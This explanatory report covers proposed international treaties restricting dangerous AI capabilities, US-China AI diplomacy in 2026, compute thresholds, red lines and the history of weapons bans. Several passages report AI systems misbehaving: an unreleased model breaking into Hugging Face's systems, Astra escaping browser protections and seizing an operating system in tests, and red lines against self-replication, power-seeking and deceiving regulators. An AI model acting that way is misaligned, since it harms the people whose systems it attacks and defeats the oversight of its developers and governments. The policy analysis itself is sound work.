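# International treaties restricting dangerous AI capabilities: campaigns, membership and verification

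## What such a treaty would be, and where diplomacy stands

An international treaty restricting dangerous AI capabilities would be a binding agreement in which states promise not to build or deploy AI systems with specified capabilities, and to stop companies under their jurisdiction from doing so. Proposals differ over which capabilities to ban. Some would ban models that can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. Others would ban superintelligence, which in most of the literature means AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Either way, the rules would apply mainly to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and to the few companies, mostly American and Chinese, that make them. As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits the capabilities of these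 models.

A capability restriction would forbid an AI model that could, for example, attack power grids, or at least forbid its release. A law against using AI for such attacks would still let a developer build the model. Campaigners also speak of red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. Nearly everything governments have agreed on so far either concerns use or is an agreement to keep talking.

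### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds the states that have consented to it. Consent usually takes two steps. A government first signs, which commits it to little beyond not undermining the treaty before ratification. It later ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and only then takes on the treaty's duties. A treaty applies to companies through the laws each state passes to carry it out, since companies are not parties themselves.

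The main example on AI is the Council of Europe's (2024) Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union. Each party to the convention must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private firms or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a government register of signatures and ratifications, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would rely mainly on its own AI Act. A developer in California has no obligations under the convention, because the United States has signed but not ratified it.

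A political declaration does not legally bind the governments that sign it. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to work together on the risks. A signatory that did nothing afterwards would still have broken its word, and critics could say so.

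A company pledge binds only the company, which can usually rewrite the terms. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. As written, that promise is closer to a capability restriction than anything in the Council of Europe's convention. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no state committed to enforcing them.

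### How a frontier model is made

What a treaty can limit, and what an inspector could check, depends on how developers make these models. They start with specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Chips are physical goods, and governments already control trade in them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under approved American export licences. Controlling who owns chips is only part of controlling who can use them. Chinese organisations had been renting computing capacity that they could not buy, so Washington also restricted access through data centres abroad.

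The next step is training. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, code and images while software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. The developer then trains the model further on tasks with feedback. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in this process. It equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak achieved in practice, times the duration. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, one H100 performs roughly 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 H100s for that period. A developer using other chips would need 29,000 H100-equivalents, meaning enough chips to match the computing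 power of 29,000 H100s. An installation of that size is expensive and draws tens of megawatts, which makes it hard to hide. This is why a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, is appealing.

The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model. Serving millions of customers takes whole data centres, but a single copy can run on a small cluster of chips, and the weights are a file that a thief could carry out on a portable drive. A limit that applies only after training therefore has to track something far easier to copy and conceal than a training run. Training compute is also only an indirect measure of the capabilities people fear. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it can design a pathogen, because a count of chips can't show this.

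This kind of checking is part of verification, which is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, chiefly by detecting violations. Enforcement is what the parties do about a violation, from making a formal complaint to imposing sanctions or, at the extreme, using force. Either can fail on its own. Inspectors might find an undeclared data centre that no government is willing to act against, or a government ready to impose sanctions might never learn that the data centre exists.

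### Three views of what to do

Some people want a broad group of governments to outlaw the most dangerous systems and then press the remaining powers to follow. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in 2025, also appeals to governments in general. Others think an agreement would achieve little unless it covers the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and unless each can check on the other, so they would begin with a verified agreement between those two. Many people want neither and would rely on national rules, deterrence or a technical lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down, but argues that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that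 nobody in Washington could name a lead that would be large enough. Qian points out that Chinese models have trailed American ones on evaluations throughout the past year, while Americans have gone on describing China as catching up. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the lead as a step towards slowing down, though it doesn't affect the case for wanting the lead for its own sake.

### The Council of Europe convention

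The Framework Convention has got further than any other treaty on AI in general, but not very far. The Dutch register, in a copy of 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, a ratification the Council of Europe (2026) also announced. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Had four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified in the first days of December 2026, the convention would have bound them from 1 April 2027.

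Even in force, the Council of Europe's convention would not limit what AI systems can do. The *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes the convention's focus as human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Article 3 excludes most of what a capability restriction would have to cover. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, so long as those activities respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model with a dangerous capability and keep it in the laboratory, and in most circumstances the only obligation that applied would be a general one on governments to exchange information about risks,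 including those that arise in research.

Article 16(4) comes closest to a prohibition, but it only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 16 also calls for testing before first use "where appropriate", but does not specify a test result that would keep a system off the market.

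The provisions for checking compliance are similarly modest. Each party must report on its own activities within two years of joining and periodically after that, set up its own independent oversight body, and settle disputes with other parties by negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no international inspections or penalties, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. Much of this is ordinary for a human rights treaty, but an agreement to restrain rival powers from building something valuable would need much stronger provisions.

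A new agreement looks easier than building a capability limit on top of the convention. The preamble provides for supplementary instruments on specific issues, but an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, and the exclusion of defence would have to be removed or worked around. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

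### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, whose companies matter most, have dealt with each other directly. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that President Trump and President Xi discussed AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not think the discussions would be happening if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

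Each side issued a text on Xi's return visit to Washington in September, and ChinaTechNews.com quoted the relevant passages of both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The passages match almost clause for clause. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also used "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text has "AI". This causes confusion, because since September the US government has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI, and its title does not commit either country to discuss machines that surpass human beings.

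The incident channel, which some have likened to the Cold War hotline, is the more concrete of the two measures, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Such a channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either government's companies build. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, opposed going further at the time, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

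Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that this came "without a commitment to slow AI development". Shared testing practices could still matter later, since restricting a capability requires an agreed way to tell whether a model has it. But exchanging practices falls short of agreeing on a test, and further short of letting the other side run it.

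Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Afterwards Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so the public evidence for it is one American official's recollection. It is also unclear what was agreed, because Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions but also said that AI should not independently authorise major military operations, a much narrower promise. As TechRadar noted, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves whatever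 the system proposes would still be "involved", and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

The understanding covers military affairs, which the Council of Europe's convention leaves out, but it restricts only the use of AI. Both armed forces could comply fully while developers in their countries built models of any capability. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

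There was no sign of change in early December. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 3 December 2026) described steadily growing contact between the US and Chinese militaries, including talks in Washington on crisis communications and in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. It also described slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was days away, expected at the G20 summit in Miami. It was still unclear whether the AI dialogue had held the exchange promised for November.

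## Deciding what to prohibit

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a post presenting the 2025 campaign, includes this principle among its sample red lines. The principle restricts how AI is used, but the United States and China have not agreed on a capability that nobody may build. A treaty restricting capabilities would have to define at least one clearly enough that officials in both countries would reach the same conclusion about the same model.

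### Four kinds of rule

Drafters can forbid a use of AI, such as mass surveillance. They can forbid a capability or behaviour, for example by banning anyone from building or releasing a model that can shut down a power grid. They can forbid training runs above a compute threshold, regardless of what the resulting model does. Or they can forbid anyone to pursue an outcome they fear, usually superintelligence.

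Proposals often treat capabilities and behaviours as one thing, but a treaty that prohibits a behaviour may still allow the capability behind it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a behavioural red line as one that a system must never cross, even when a user tells it to. A model that could explain how to weaponise a pathogen but always refused would satisfy that rule, though it would break a rule against models with the ability. People keep finding prompts that get round refusals, so a government might reasonably insist on the stricter rule against the ability itself.

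The list of red lines that campaigners cite most combines limits on AI systems' capabilities with limits on their behaviour. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on it in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. Nor should a system substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. These lines mostly limit capabilities. The remaining line, against actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", limits behaviour. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers and asks governments to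 register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.

Four questions help in comparing candidate rules. Can states agree on what the words mean? Could someone detect a breach before it caused harm? Does the rule cover harmful things without forbidding harmless ones? Will it still work after a few years of technical progress?

| What the rule forbids | Agreed meaning? | Breach visible before harm? | Tracks the danger? | Survives progress? |
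|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Usually possible | Often not | Closely, for the use it names | Well |
| A capability or behaviour | Possible with detailed definitions | Yes, if testing is early and good enough | Closely | The wording may, but tests need replacing |
| Training above a compute threshold | Yes, once states settle how to count | Yes, while the run is under way | Loosely | Only with regular revision |
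| Pursuit of superintelligence | Difficult | Doubtful | Closely, for the gravest danger | The wording may |

Bans on uses are the easiest to write, but they tend to take effect only after harm has begun. Mass surveillance goes on for years and its victims can complain, so a government that broke a ban on it might still face pressure to stop. But the first sign that someone had misused a model to engineer a pandemic could be the outbreak. This is the main reason to consider restricting what models can do and how developers make them.

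### No autonomous self-replication

A rule against AI systems copying themselves without permission has the advantage of prohibiting a specific event, the appearance of a working copy on another machine. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts this with power-seeking, where a system might ask for more computing power simply to finish a harmless job. The essay suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That definition is more precise, but it could also cover a program that installs useful software.

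The IDAIS wording is harder to apply than the name suggests, because it also covers improvement and the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, and AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models. In the discussion below the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one commenter asked whether the rule would apply only to fully autonomous improvement, and pointed out that a human who rubber-stamps a machine's decisions might not slow it much. Another thought the ban too broad, since it would also cover evolutionary algorithms, an old technique in which candidate programs reproduce inside a simulation. Someone replied that copying inside a contained experiment is quite different from releasing something that spreads across the internet. That seems right, and a drafter could make that distinction in a sentence, but the question about rubber-stamping is much harder to settle.

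OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's own danger thresholds, defines replication more narrowly. A model would have to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep itself running and commit illegal acts, and together these would have to result in severe harm. But a narrower definition lets a model come closer to causing harm before it breaks the rule. That version of the framework listed replication only as a research category, meaning it did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for close tracking.

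Testers could look for the capability on an isolated network before release, which matters because a copy that has spread may be impossible to recall. The wording should also outlast changes in how developers build models. But it covers only part of the danger, since a single copy running exactly where its owner put it could help with a biological weapon. There is also some dispute about whether models already have the capability. A commenter on the Global Call's post cited a paper whose title states that they do, and another replied that the paper demonstrated copying in principle and that current systems could not yet sustain it across the internet. A treaty that prohibited the bare ability to copy might therefore outlaw models already in use, so negotiators would probably choose something closer to OpenAI's definition.

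### No substantial help in making biological weapons

Almost every government has joined the Biological Weapons Convention and so already accepts the aim of this rule. The word "substantial" is hard to define, because a drafter has to say who receives the help, what they can then do, and what they could have done without it.

OpenAI's framework answers all of these. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because, if testers compared each model with the best one already on sale, every release might add only an acceptable amount of help while the total increase became unacceptable. A model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,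 or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological agent without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. States could disagree about which threshold to ban, but they would be choosing between definite options.

This rule targets its danger more closely than a ban on self-replication or a limit on training does. Noticing a breach in time depends on testing before release, and a model that passes may become more dangerous later, when someone trains it further or connects it to better tools. If the developer has published the weights by then, no one can withdraw the model. The rule would also restrict knowledge of how pathogens spread, which is useful to people designing vaccines. Under the proposal in the OECD site's essay, models would have to refuse weapons-related help to unauthorised users. A licensed laboratory could still get help, but safety would depend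 on refusals and on checking who the user is.

Another problem is whether developers can show that systems based on large language models will stay within a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that "probably they cannot". The models' internal workings are opaque, and people deliberately search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts proves little. The essay argues that developers should then redesign their systems, as the designer of an unsafe nuclear plant would have to. If governments required such proof, even a narrow-sounding rule about pathogens would keep nearly every current frontier model off the market. A workable treaty would have to specify how much evidence is enough.

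### No training above 10^24 operations

The fullest draft of a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose two main thresholds. Parties would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training below 10^22 would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

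On the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^24 would take about 290 H100s for 100 days. Those chips would cost roughly $9 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025. Scher and colleagues also estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in around a week, assuming the chips run at close to peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak, it would take about 18 days. Hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the 10^22 threshold by accident, but a modest company could cross the 10^24 threshold.

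The upper threshold is below the scale of models already in use when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because developers had published the weights of many of them, which nobody could take back.

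Scher and colleagues set the limit so low mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high is far worse than one that is too low. They would rather restrict capabilities directly, but say that no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms, which, on the estimate they use, cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. They also note that arms control has required cuts below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major powers scrap warships. This reasoning makes sense for people who think the danger is extinction, but a government worried mainly about cybercrime would have little reason to accept a limit so far below the frontier.

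*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a ban at the same figure two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10^21. The two drafts agree only in part. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues take the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total in whatever format the developer used. Miotti would also prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit, which would now require withdrawing many models. States could settle these points in an annex, but they would have to do so before they could claim to have agreed on a number.

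A compute threshold could let inspectors stop a large training run before the model exists, because the run takes weeks or months on equipment they can find. But compute is a crude measure of danger. A threshold would stop a large model whose only use was harmless, while a small specialised model that helped design toxins might fall below 10^22 and need no permission. The threshold also needs frequent revision. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year, and the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

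### Forbidding superintelligence itself

Both drafts also ban superintelligence. Miotti defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains, and would also ban human-level AI, which he defines by performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Two governments could test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it met either definition. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. This describes the danger exactly, but no inspector could safely test for it. Their draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The ban on superintelligence explains why the treaty exists, but in practice the treaty would restrict AI development mainly through its compute thresholds.

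OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the press reported at the start of December 2026, takes a more permissive approach. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from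 the company's internal code. A single number for capability would be very useful to treaty drafters, but perplexity would need a common test that every laboratory ran in the same way, and it would still miss one of the main ways in which models improve.

### OpenAI reaches its own limit

The pledge AI companies made at Seoul left each company to set its own risk thresholds. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, 27 countries and the EU also committed there to identifying thresholds that no frontier system should cross without effective safeguards. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* objects that companies can set their thresholds too high or set none. It still cites OpenAI's framework as a sign that red lines are already in operation, because the framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability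 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level, and was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser's protections, and had gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September,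 at first limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Some of this is encouraging for supporters of a treaty limiting capabilities. OpenAI had published the definition more than a year before it needed it, found the capability in testing before the public had the model, and delayed work somewhat to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. Under the framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership may reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. It had paused parts of Astra's development in the preceding weeks and continued others, so the "halt" in the framework was in practice a requirement to add protections.

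The rule has also changed. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* let the company deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced these ceilings with a judgment about whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. On 18 August 2026, while still assessing Astra, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again. A company may have good reasons to revise its rules as it learns, but no government would accept a treaty limit that a rival could rewrite when close to reaching it.

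The threshold also did not cover an earlier accident. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had not placed that model at the Critical level, since Astra was the first to be placed there. A ban on deploying dangerous models would not have applied either, because the model had not been released.

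Whether Astra would have broken an international rule depends on the rule's wording. IDAIS wanted no system to be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" causing serious losses, and Astra looks like a breach on OpenAI's own description. The Global Call's sample rule forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of systems that could disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI could say that it had controlled the release, a defence that depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests before any further filters. By late October, OpenAI had released a second Critical model to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at half the price of its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

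This is also a problem for the MIRI draft, which would let existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model exists that can cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training. If Critical cyber capability is dangerous enough to meet that description, a treaty that limited only new training would already be too late to prevent the danger.

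### Whether such bans are too broad or too vague

The same model may process invoices, write software and help a criminal attack a hospital. Critics can therefore say that a ban on the dangerous uses will either also cover the model's other uses or depend on definitions nobody can apply. Scher and colleagues partly agree, admitting that the definition of AI in their draft treaty may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They chose a broad definition because a treaty that covered only today's methods would encourage researchers to invent others.

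They answer that the prohibitions can be much narrower than the definition. Training an ordinary spellchecker takes far fewer than 10^22 operations, so the training limits would never affect it. The draft also allows exemptions, even above 10^24 operations, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe, unless the United States or China objects.

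That answers most of the complaint about vagueness, but less of the complaint about breadth. A limit of 10^24 would still stop the next general-purpose model, even though most of its uses would be harmless. Exemptions work well for inherently specialised products, such as software that steers a car, but badly for a large language model that its developer calls medical, because a model that can read and reason about the medical literature can probably do many other things. Inspectors would have to find out what those are, which would require the judgements about capabilities that the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

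Critics of capability bans have a strong case on power-seeking and on superintelligence defined by comparison with people, but a weaker one on biological weapons, where a drafter can specify the user, the task and the baseline, as OpenAI's thresholds do. Applying such a definition would still take judgment, and after Astra, rival governments seem unlikely to leave that judgment to the developer.

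## How earlier campaigns won weapons bans

Governments have outlawed several weapons since the end of the Cold War, usually after years of pressure from people outside government. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, antipersonnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017, though no nuclear power has joined the 2017 treaty. The landmine treaty is the most encouraging precedent for people who want a broad group of states to ban dangerous AI. A coalition of charities and mostly middle-sized states secured it within fourteen months of deciding to negotiate, although all five permanent members of the UN Security Council opposed their method.

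### How the landmine treaty came about

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after it was laid. In 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) to raise awareness and seek a worldwide ban. Its members talked mainly about civilians who had lost their legs and much less about the mine's role in military planning. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, treats the campaign as a case of civil society teaching states what their security interests were.

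Inside the Canadian government, military expertise was no longer enough to settle the debate over landmines once it turned to injured civilians and the cost of clearance. In *The Ottawa Process*, a review of early studies of the campaign, Collins (1998) recounts that the foreign minister, André Ouellet, saw that paying to clear mines was futile while armies laid new ones. The defence minister blocked his proposal to destroy Canada's stockpile and would accept only a moratorium on exports. Ouellet then announced his "personal view" that governments should ban mines everywhere. An official in his ministry faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, the national coalition of campaigners, which flooded Ouellet's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy.

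Diplomats first tried to deal with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe the dismay when a review conference ended in May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban, though more than 40 states already wanted one. The new definition of an anti-personnel mine covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so governments could claim that a mine had some other primary purpose.

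Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty took part fully and 24 sent observers. In his closing speech, Lloyd Axworthy, who had succeeded Ouellet, challenged them to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He hadn't warned them, and many diplomats thought the idea rash, but the campaigners gave him a standing ovation.

The deadline left little time to write a text, and Austria circulated a draft within weeks. A core group of states divided the rest of the work. *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, lists Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa among the group's members. This range of countries made the ban hard to dismiss as a European project. Austria hosted a meeting on the text in February 1997, Germany one on verification in April, and Belgium a political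 conference in June. Norway hosted the final negotiation in September, chaired by Jakob Selebi of South Africa.

The rules for that last meeting in Oslo were as important as the deadline. In Belgium, 97 governments had signed a declaration committing them to a comprehensive ban and to signing it by the end of the year. Only those governments could vote in Oslo, and they could decide any point by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. Governments that opposed the ban could attend as observers but could no longer block it.

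The United States tested these rules. It announced on 18 August that it would be a full participant, which somewhat surprised the Acronym Institute, a group that followed the talks. According to Maslen and Herby, it asked for exceptions for Korea, where American planners relied on mines to slow an invasion from the North, for antipersonnel mines packed together with antivehicle mines, and for mines that one state keeps on another's territory. It also wanted a longer delay before the rules applied. Canada wavered. Axworthy spoke publicly of "transitional measures" for Korea, and one of his officials told campaigners that he could perhaps understand an exception. Celina Tuttle of Mines Action Canada replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" When Canada supported giving the Americans more time in the final hours, her organisation accused the government of selling out.

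The conference refused the exceptions, the United States pulled out, and the others adopted the treaty on 18 September. More than 120 governments signed it that December, and it entered into force in March 1999. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They may not attach reservations, which would exempt them from parts of the treaty. The drafters deleted the word "primarily" from the definition of an antipersonnel mine. A state can keep a small number of mines to train its clearance teams. It has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its land, and it can ask for more time to finish clearance. Mines aimed at vehicles remain legal.

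Supporters of the landmine ban disagreed about verification. Some wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons, while Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought that detailed checking was unnecessary in a humanitarian treaty and might put states off joining. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted an independent body to investigate reports of use, but urged governments not to delay the ban over it. Governments settled on regular reports from each party to the UN Secretary-General, with the possibility of a fact-finding mission if other parties doubted its compliance. The ICBL does much of the remaining monitoring through its annual *Landmine Monitor*, which names states that use or produce mines, whether or not they have joined the treaty.

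### Three other bans

The other bans came about in noticeably different ways.

| Weapon | From campaign to treaty | Parties | Major holders outside | How anyone checks compliance | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | About six years, to 1995 | About 110 | None of the largest; the US, Russia and China all joined | No procedure | Hard to tell, since few armies wanted them |
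| Landmines | Five years, to 1997 | 162 | US, Russia, China, India, Israel | Parties' reports, possible fact-finding missions, campaigners' monitoring | Long restraint by some, now weakening |
| Cluster munitions | Five years, to 2008 | 112 | US, Russia, China, India | Parties' reports, requests for clarification, campaigners' monitoring | Weak; five outsiders used them in 2025–26 |
| Nuclear weapons | Ten years, to 2017 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Existing inspections of civilian nuclear material; checks on disarmament still under discussion | None visible on arsenals |

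Unlike the other bans, the ban on blinding lasers came from the CCW, the consensus forum that failed to ban mines a few months later. The ICRC began convening experts on the subject in 1989, and governments adopted the ban in October 1995, before any army had come to depend on the weapon. Maslen and Herby call this agreement to prohibit a weapon in advance "a basis for hope". But the rule that the great powers accepted is narrow. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. It doesn't ban development either. Maslen and Herby point out that the landmine treaty was the first treaty of humanitarian law to do that. A restriction on AI capabilities would have to go further than the laser protocol, since its purpose would be to stop people from building something. No army is known to have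 used blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban, although that may only mean that armies had little interest in them.

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, many of which fail to explode and lie in fields like landmines. Campaigners formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. When the CCW again failed to agree on a ban, Norway and other willing states negotiated a treaty outside it in about fifteen months, from February 2007 to May 2008. The treaty made more concessions than the landmine treaty had. It exempted some weapons that carry only a few, more reliable submunitions, and it let parties keep fighting alongside allies that had not joined.

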